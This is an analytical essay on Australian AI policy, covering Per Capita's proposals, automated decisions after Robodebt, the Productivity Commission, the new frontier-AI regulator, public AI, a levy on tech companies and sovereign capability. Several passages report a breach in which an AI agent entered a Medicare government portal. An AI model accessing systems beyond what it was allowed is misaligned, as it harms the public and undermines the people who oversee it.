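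In its second recommendation, Per Capita wanted any end user to be able to explain an AI system's process and result, yet it described the reasoning of AI systems as "currently unknowable". Read strictly, this would mean agencies could hardly use AI for decisions about people. Per Capita listed milder measures: plain descriptions, flow charts, free public training, and case studies of intended and unintended results. These would help people understand what a system is supposed to do, but someone whose payment has stopped needs to know why it stopped in their case.

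The publication rule is simple and would be useful because the public would know which supplier to question. Per Capita also called for penalties, pointing out that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct over Robodebt and none had lost their jobs.

The Senate committee's Recommendation 11 had already supported a right to ask for meaningful information about how a substantially automated decision was made. Its Recommendation 12 called for the government to carry out the Robodebt royal commission's proposals for a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. The Australian Government replied that it was considering the right to information and had accepted the royal commission's proposals. The Attorney-General's Department was developing a technology-neutral framework, which would apply to AI and simpler systems alike. Per Capita's first recommendation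 took the opposite approach, but the Robodebt example suggests that the government was right.

Progress has been slow. In mid-2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* again listed the framework as something to develop. The privacy-policy rule starts sooner, on 10 December 2026. According to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, the privacy regulator reads the rule broadly, so an organisation cannot avoid it merely by having a person review the computer's output. But the rule requires only a general notice about the kinds of decisions involved, not an explanation of a person's own case. The government has in effect refused Per Capita's proposal for a higher risk threshold for AI, and Per Capita's other proposals on automated decisions remain deferred.

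### The case for relying on existing law

The most influential argument against an AI Act came from the Productivity Commission. In its August 2025 interim report, it advised the government to look for gaps in existing law first, use AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, and pause work on the mandatory guardrails in the meantime. It estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that poorly designed rules would limit that gain. Discrimination is illegal whether a manager or a computer makes the decision, so a separate AI law may duplicate existing duties or create two standards for the same harm.

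The Coalition senators on the 2024 committee had also dissented from its report. They commented on all 13 recommendations but proposed no alternatives for the government to respond to.

Per Capita disputed popular claims about AI and productivity in *Checking for MistAIkes*, published the same month as the commission's report, and made a submission to the commission in September. If the expected gains are exaggerated, so is the cost of delaying them. But how much of the gain the rules would delay matters more than the total, since guardrails for high-risk uses would leave most uses alone. If the gains were $116 billion spread evenly over ten years, and the rules delayed a tenth of them by one year, the delay would cost roughly $1.2 billion, a substantial sum but about one per cent of the total. A law that covered every general-purpose model would cost more, which is why the breadth of the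 Senate's third recommendation matters so much to industry.

The Medicare breach has since exposed a weakness in the commission's approach. ABC News reported that, months after an AI agent entered a government portal, it was still unclear whether anyone had broken Australian law. Hacking offences generally depend on a person's intent, and in this case there may have been none. The government had shelved the guardrails before completing a thorough search for gaps in the law, which might have found this one.

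### From guardrails to frontier standards

The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails and left existing laws to deal with most of the risks. In its April 2026 response to the Senate, the Australian Government described those laws as "the foundation" of its approach and did not mention the guardrails. It pointed to a new AI Safety Institute, funded with $29.8 million over four years, that would test advanced models and advise ministers, but said the institute "will not be a regulator". The government had by then effectively refused both the AI Act and the AI Commissioner.

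The government changed course within months. On 15 July, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, ministers announced an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department and mandatory Australian Standards for AI, which they expected to legislate in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of policy. The change was towards binding law, but the announcement dealt mainly with the power, water and location of large data centres. In their consumer safety priorities, the ministers also promised to legislate a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for building safety into their products.

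Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, after the Coalition proposed it and the government agreed. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, expected the committee to consider whether higher-risk uses needed further mandatory guardrails, but noted that a single economy-wide framework had already been "ruled-out". In September the government began consulting on mandatory AI infrastructure standards. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) lists frontier model safety among the topics, alongside data centre power and water use.

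According to Neely, the safety proposals included incident reporting for companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models, and the infrastructure rules would apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more.

News of the Medicare breach then made safety a higher priority. In October the joint committee wrote to the Prime Minister with early advice, Xinhua reported. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. OpenAI's Kwon supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents, so at least one large developer would accept a narrow legal duty.

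Albanese announced a regulator on 10 November. Under the planned law, all frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls from development to deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies that failed to comply would face significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

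The joint committee's final report followed later that month and made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a new safety regulator among its subjects. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia.

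The planned regulator partly meets Per Capita's request for an AI Commissioner. It would have real powers, and the law would identify who faces the consequences, as Guiao had demanded in his criticism of "responsible AI". But the regulator would cover only frontier companies. A small firm selling a biased tenant-screening tool would still be subject to existing consumer, privacy and discrimination law. The government has refused the economy-wide Act, along with its lists of high-, medium- and low-risk activities. It has not yet explained how the new standards would apply to models already on the market.

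There is little sign that Per Capita's submissions led to the regulator's creation. Albanese presented it as a response to the OpenAI breach, and its main duties concern the testing and security of advanced models, which none of the centre's four recommendations in 2024 covered.

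## Dependence on technology companies and the case for public AI

Australia would still depend on foreign AI companies even if a safety regulator made them more careful. Guiao saw that dependence as a problem in its own right. In July 2023 he asked for independent oversight of AI bodies that technology companies fund. By May 2024 he wanted Australia to build its own AI for public services and have the companies pay part of the cost.

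### Oversight of company-funded bodies

Guiao accepted that governments might be unable to match Google's spending and might welcome its funding. But he thought that any government or non-profit AI programme that took money from technology companies should disclose it and submit to independent oversight, because the funder has an interest in promoting its own business. His recommendation covered research bodies, training hubs and networks.

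A funder can influence an organisation without dictating what it publishes. If a company funds a centre that advises small businesses on AI, the advice could be accurate but leave out how hard it is to switch suppliers, because the staff hope to renew the grant. Disclosure would alert readers to the company's interest, and a reviewer might notice the omission. Guiao did not say who the reviewer would be, how large a grant would trigger a review, or what would happen after an unfavourable review.

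His main example was the National AI Centre, then run by the national science agency, CSIRO. He described it as part of Google's Digital Future Initiative, a pledge of A$1 billion over five years. That description is misleading about who funded the centre. The federal government announced it in the May 2021 budget, six months before Google's pledge, and set aside A$53.8 million over four years for it and four related centres for business. Google's pledge covered research, infrastructure and partnerships in general, and Guiao did not say how much of it, if any, went to the centre.

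He also wrote that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team whose research was critical of large AI models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru maintains that the company fired her. Even if her account is right, the case is about an employee, and a company has less control over an outside body than over its own staff. The more relevant danger here is that a company can decline to fund an outside body again.

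The centre has since moved to the industry department. The Parliament of Australia's list of written answers shows that the department was answering senators' questions about the centre by August 2024. The Australian Government now calls it the leading government body helping industry to benefit from AI. A minister is therefore accountable for it, but this is not independent oversight. Because the centre's job is to promote AI adoption, it has reason to play down the drawbacks, whoever funds it.

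The government has at most partly adopted Guiao's proposal. The closest it has come is a set of general rules on conflicts of interest. In its response to a separate Senate inquiry into the local technology sector, the Australian Government (2025) pointed to September 2025 guidance on managing conflicts when agencies deal with outside organisations. The review behind the guidance covered advice, grants and consultation as well as purchasing. It followed a breach of confidentiality by the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and had nothing to do with AI. The guidance would help if a supplier were advising an agency on rules for its own products, but it provides no independent reviewer for a university or charity that takes a company's money.

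### The case for "public AI"

In *A Public, Australian AI*, Guiao moved from scrutinising technology companies to proposing to replace some of what they supply. He used "public AI" to mean AI that is Australian-owned, not-for-profit and built for public services and communities. An Australian start-up selling to the government would meet the first condition but not the others.

Per Capita based its case for public AI on the experience of social media. Over more than a decade, governments and other public bodies came to rely on private platforms to spread news, issue disaster warnings and consult communities, and the Federal Court put trials on YouTube. The platforms were designed to hold people's attention, and Guiao blamed this for disinformation, polarisation and weaker journalism. He expected AI to have an even larger effect, and wanted Australia to have a public alternative before it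 came to depend on private AI in the same way.

The comparison is only partly convincing. People find it hard to leave a social network because their friends and customers are on it. A government agency that uses an AI model to summarise letters has no such tie and could switch to a competitor's model. The agency is more likely to be stuck with the cloud service that holds its data and the software its staff have learned to use. An Australian model running on the same foreign cloud would not end that dependence.

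Guiao cited a CSIRO report that found that 73 per cent of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other AI products, came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. These figures don't measure market concentration, because they don't show how many companies made the American models and they count every model equally, regardless of how many people use it.

Guiao added two Australian cases of dependence on foreign technology. During the Black Summer bushfires, satellite images arrived with a 24-hour delay, which made them useless for following the fires, and they showed Australia in less detail than the United States. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew from negotiations over a top-secret cloud service for the Department of Defence. He said the withdrawal disrupted several sensitive projects, including one to integrate the department's data.

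Neither case involved an AI model. The bushfire case is the stronger example, because the supplier had designed its system around another country's needs, and AI developers could easily do the same. But fixing that problem would have taken a better satellite service, which a public chatbot would not have provided. The Defence case is less clear. Guiao's source for the collapse of the data project is a news report about governance failures in an A$100 million contract with the consulting firm KPMG, so Microsoft's exit was probably not the only cause. A second supplier or a firmer contract might also have protected the department at much lower cost than building its own service.

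### Company tax and an AI levy

Guiao preferred that the money come from the companies' ordinary tax. Using figures that the Sydney Morning Herald had compiled from Australian Taxation Office data, he pointed out that Microsoft declared only 6.4 per cent of its 2021–22 Australian income as taxable, Facebook 8.8 per cent and Google 18.2 per cent. He concluded that their tax structures let them pay much less than they should.

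The percentages alone do not show this, because total income is counted before costs and taxable income after deductions. A supermarket chain with honest accounts would also declare taxable income equal to a small share of its sales. The three companies paid between 25.6 and 30 per cent of their taxable income in tax, close to the standard company rate of 30 per cent.

Any tax avoidance would be in the deductions. Suppose a local subsidiary sells software for $100, pays its American parent $85 for the licence and spends $8 on staff and offices, leaving $7 of taxable income. If an unrelated distributor would have paid only $60 for the same licence, the subsidiary has moved $25 of profit out of Australia. The tables don't show these internal prices. Microsoft earns much higher margins worldwide than 6.4 per cent, so its Australian figure deserves scrutiny, although most of its engineering is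 also done elsewhere.

Guiao wanted a special levy on the largest AI companies if the government could not fix the tax problem, but he did not propose a rate. The table below shows what a levy of 1 per cent of total income would have raised in 2021–22. The rate is illustrative, and the other figures come from Per Capita's tables, rounded to the nearest million Australian dollars.

| Company | Total income | Taxable income | Tax payable | Illustrative 1% levy |
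|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6,297 | 401 | 120 | 63 |
| Google Australia | 1,789 | 326 | 83 | 18 |
| Facebook Australia | 1,147 | 101 | 30 | 11 |
| All three | 9,233 | 827 | 234 | 92 |

A levy of about A$92 million would have raised the three companies' combined tax bill by about 40 per cent, though it is small compared with their A$9.23 billion of income. Microsoft's bill would have risen by about half and Google's by about a fifth, because a levy on income ignores costs. Ignoring costs is an advantage if Microsoft's low taxable income is the result of profit shifting, but unfair if it reflects real costs.

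Taxing more of these companies' income under company tax could raise far more than the levy. If 30 per cent of Microsoft's income had been taxable, again purely for illustration, its bill would have been about A$567 million instead of A$120 million. The best argument for the levy is probably that it is simpler. To collect more company tax, the tax office would have to prove that the internal prices were wrong, which can take years, whereas 1 per cent of income is easy to calculate.

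Most of Microsoft's income in 2021–22 came from ordinary software and cloud services, so the levy would have taxed those more than AI. The companies could pass some of the levy on to customers, including the government, which is a large customer of Microsoft. The levy would also probably cause a trade dispute, because it would fall almost entirely on American firms.

In support of the levy, Guiao cited a Tech Council of Australia forecast that AI could be worth A$45 billion to A$115 billion to the country by 2030. He noted that Microsoft was a co-author. The forecast is a weak basis for a levy because it estimates the opportunity for the whole country, not the suppliers' profits.

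InDaily's *Call for extra tax on companies replacing workers with AI* (2024) described another AI tax that the Senate committee heard about, under which businesses would pay more if they replaced staff with AI. That would tax the companies that use AI, and officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. Guiao's levy would avoid that problem because AI suppliers would pay it whether or not anyone lost a job.

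### Open models and datasets

Guiao also wanted a law to make foundation models and their datasets open source and available to the public, especially to universities and researchers. Few universities can afford to train a large model, but many could adapt one. A university could run an open model on its own computers, without sending sensitive data abroad, and the developer could not later withdraw that copy.

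Opening the datasets would conflict with his demand that creators be paid. If a developer trained on a novel and then had to publish its dataset, anyone could download the novel. The novelist might be paid for the training but lose sales to the free copy. Personal information in the dataset would also become public, contrary to the data minimisation he asked for in 2023. Per Capita came close to recognising the problem when it contrasted commercial payments for data with open models that would benefit "the whole community rather than individual rights holders", but it did not say which should prevail.

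Developers could reduce the conflict by releasing a model without its data, or by letting approved researchers study the data on a secure system. Either option would support most of the research Guiao had in mind.

Opening the models themselves raises a safety problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. A duty to publish frontier models would be hard to reconcile with the security controls in the law that Albanese announced in November 2026. Guiao's rule was also extremely broad, because it covered models that include Australian data, as almost any model trained on the public web does. The government has in effect refused this proposal.

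### What the senators heard

Guiao and Lewis appeared before the Senate committee on 21 May 2024, thirteen days after the publication date Per Capita gives for the paper. Searches found neither the hearing transcript nor the text of submission 20, so the committee's final report is the best guide to both. The report's chapter on industry has one paragraph on Guiao's warning about foreign dominance. He named Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the warning led to a call for Australia to build critical AI infrastructure.

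The committee's quotations from that evidence and from submission 20 match the wording of *A Public, Australian AI*. Guiao may have read from the paper at the hearing, and the submission was probably the paper or a close version of it.

The committee reported Guiao's call for sovereign capability but left out the most distinctive part of his case. In the paper, he called sovereign capability "only a part of the solution" and insisted on AI for the public good without a profit motive. He may not have made this further point at the hearing.

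### Renting, adapting or building

At the same hearing, Professor Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney gave the senators three options, according to the trade news site InnovationAus. Australia could use the leading American models and accept their limited transparency, use open-source models and accept weaker performance, or develop its own models with Australian data and experts.

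An agency that wants a chatbot to explain welfare payments could rent an American model and get good answers quickly, but the supplier could raise the price or change the model. The agency could instead train an open model further on Australian law and its own guidance. It could keep that version for as long as it liked, but would inherit whatever the original developer put in. Building a model from the start would let the agency choose all the data, but would require a large specialist team and might produce worse answers.

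InnovationAus reported a claim that Australia could gain sovereign AI capability for about A$100 million in computing costs. Guiao's levy, at the illustrative rate of 1 per cent, would nearly cover that in a year. But CSIRO gave the committee a similar figure for the more modest goal of adapting an existing model, using 50 specialised servers. It estimated that building a model from scratch, on the scale of those behind ChatGPT at the time, would require 1,250 servers at about A$563 million, or close to A$1 billion with other costs. The levy would take six to eleven years to raise that much, and by then a model of that kind would be long out of date.

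CSIRO's lower figure is also hard to follow. At the quoted price of A$450,000 each, 50 servers cost A$22.5 million, so more than three-quarters of the A$100 million must be for other things. These other costs make up a much smaller share of the larger estimate. The committee did not explain the difference, so the cost of adapting a model is quite uncertain.

Several witnesses and submitters doubted that Australia should build a general-purpose model. The Australian Research Data Commons warned that a model that could not compete globally would not deliver the expected benefits, and ruled out a wholly Australian one. Monash University preferred an open model built by an international consortium of governments and public scientists. Davis himself advised against a "moonshot-style effort" and wanted an independent study first.

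Professor Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide made the best case for building a model. He argued that the main benefit would be the infrastructure for an AI industry, with the model itself secondary. He also warned that foreign-owned AI could send the profits of mining and agriculture overseas. But he wanted government money to support private developers with commercial aims, which is far from Guiao's not-for-profit approach. Adapting open models would also train local engineers, at perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the cost of building a new one.

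Complete independence is unrealistic on any of these routes. CSIRO's submission defined sovereign capability as complete independence, but its cost estimates assumed servers with chips from the American company Nvidia. Its earlier report used a looser definition that allowed a country to rely on foreign models if it had the skills and alternatives to cope when one became too expensive or unavailable. That is a more useful goal, and such skills and alternatives would have helped in both of Guiao's examples.

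### Small public tools

Guiao's last measure was less ambitious and more practical, since it would not require a new general-purpose model. He wanted the public service to develop AI for community use and not-for-profit organisations to receive grants to build their own products.

A University of Sydney prototype suggests what this might involve. *Policymakers need sovereign AI, not commercial gadgets* (Ciriello, Thow and Chen, 2026) describes the system, which helps officials with trade and nutrition policy. The team selected open-access, peer-reviewed research and indexed it by hand. When an official asks a question, the system finds relevant passages in that collection and a language model writes an answer from them, with links to the sources. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets users check an answer, although the model can still misstate a source.

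Ciriello and colleagues found that the tool needed constant work to update and re-index the evidence and watch for bias. Web-based versions cost less than versions on local systems but protected data less well. The researchers reported no accuracy figures or comparison with commercial tools, so although the project shows that a small team can build such a tool, it doesn't show that the tool works better than ChatGPT. Although the project is a model of Australian sovereignty, the German government's development agency supported it.

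### Recommendation 4 and the government's answer

The Senate committee rejected the most expensive version of public AI, a general-purpose model backed by the government. It agreed with the Productivity Commission that the government should instead concentrate on specialised models and on applications built on companies' general-purpose models. In Recommendation 4, the committee asked the government to keep increasing its support for sovereign AI capability, with a focus on Australia's existing strengths and First Nations perspectives. It did not require any of this AI to be publicly owned or not-for-profit.

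The Australian Government's 2026 response mostly listed existing or previously announced programmes. They included A$362 million in research grants and A$1 billion for critical technologies, of which AI is only one. A new "AI Accelerator" would fund partnerships between businesses and researchers in 2026 and 2027. The government offered not-for-profit organisations training and templates for adopting AI, whereas Guiao had wanted them to receive grants to build it.

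The closest match to his idea is GovAI, a hosting service that the government launched in July 2025 so agencies could develop their own AI tools on a secure platform in Australia. The government has since added plans for GovAI Chat, a generative AI tool for public servants. It describes the tool as government-controlled but does not identify in its response who made the underlying model. GovAI therefore gives agencies more control over their data without necessarily making them less dependent on foreign developers. It is also mainly for public servants, not the communities Guiao had in mind. His proposal for public-service AI is best described as partly adopted.

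Guiao wanted companies to open their datasets to the public and pay for Australian ones. Ministers were instead exploring how to open valuable public datasets to AI developers, and the government's response did not mention a charge.

The Australian Government made firmer changes to its purchasing rules. Since 17 November 2025, most federal agencies have had to invite only Australian businesses to bid for smaller contracts, according to the government's answer to the technology inquiry. This opened about 31,000 contracts to local firms, worth almost A$2 billion in total, or an average of roughly A$65,000 each. That is enough for a local developer to build a useful tool but not for Defence to buy a top-secret cloud service.

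The National AI Plan of December 2025 combined support for local capability with efforts to attract foreign investment. The two can work together, since foreign-owned data centres could host Australian models. Seeking foreign investment also gives the government a reason to avoid new charges on the companies it wants to attract. Inside Story reported that AI companies had been seeking concessions on land, law, energy and water for their data centres. Ciriello and colleagues objected that sovereignty required democratic control as well as data centres on Australian soil.

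In September 2026, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering was still asking the government to make sovereign AI capability a national priority in its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026). By December, there was no sign of an AI levy or a government-built general-purpose model. Ministers do not appear to have explicitly ruled out either, but their policy of courting technology companies and building on existing models amounts to refusing both.
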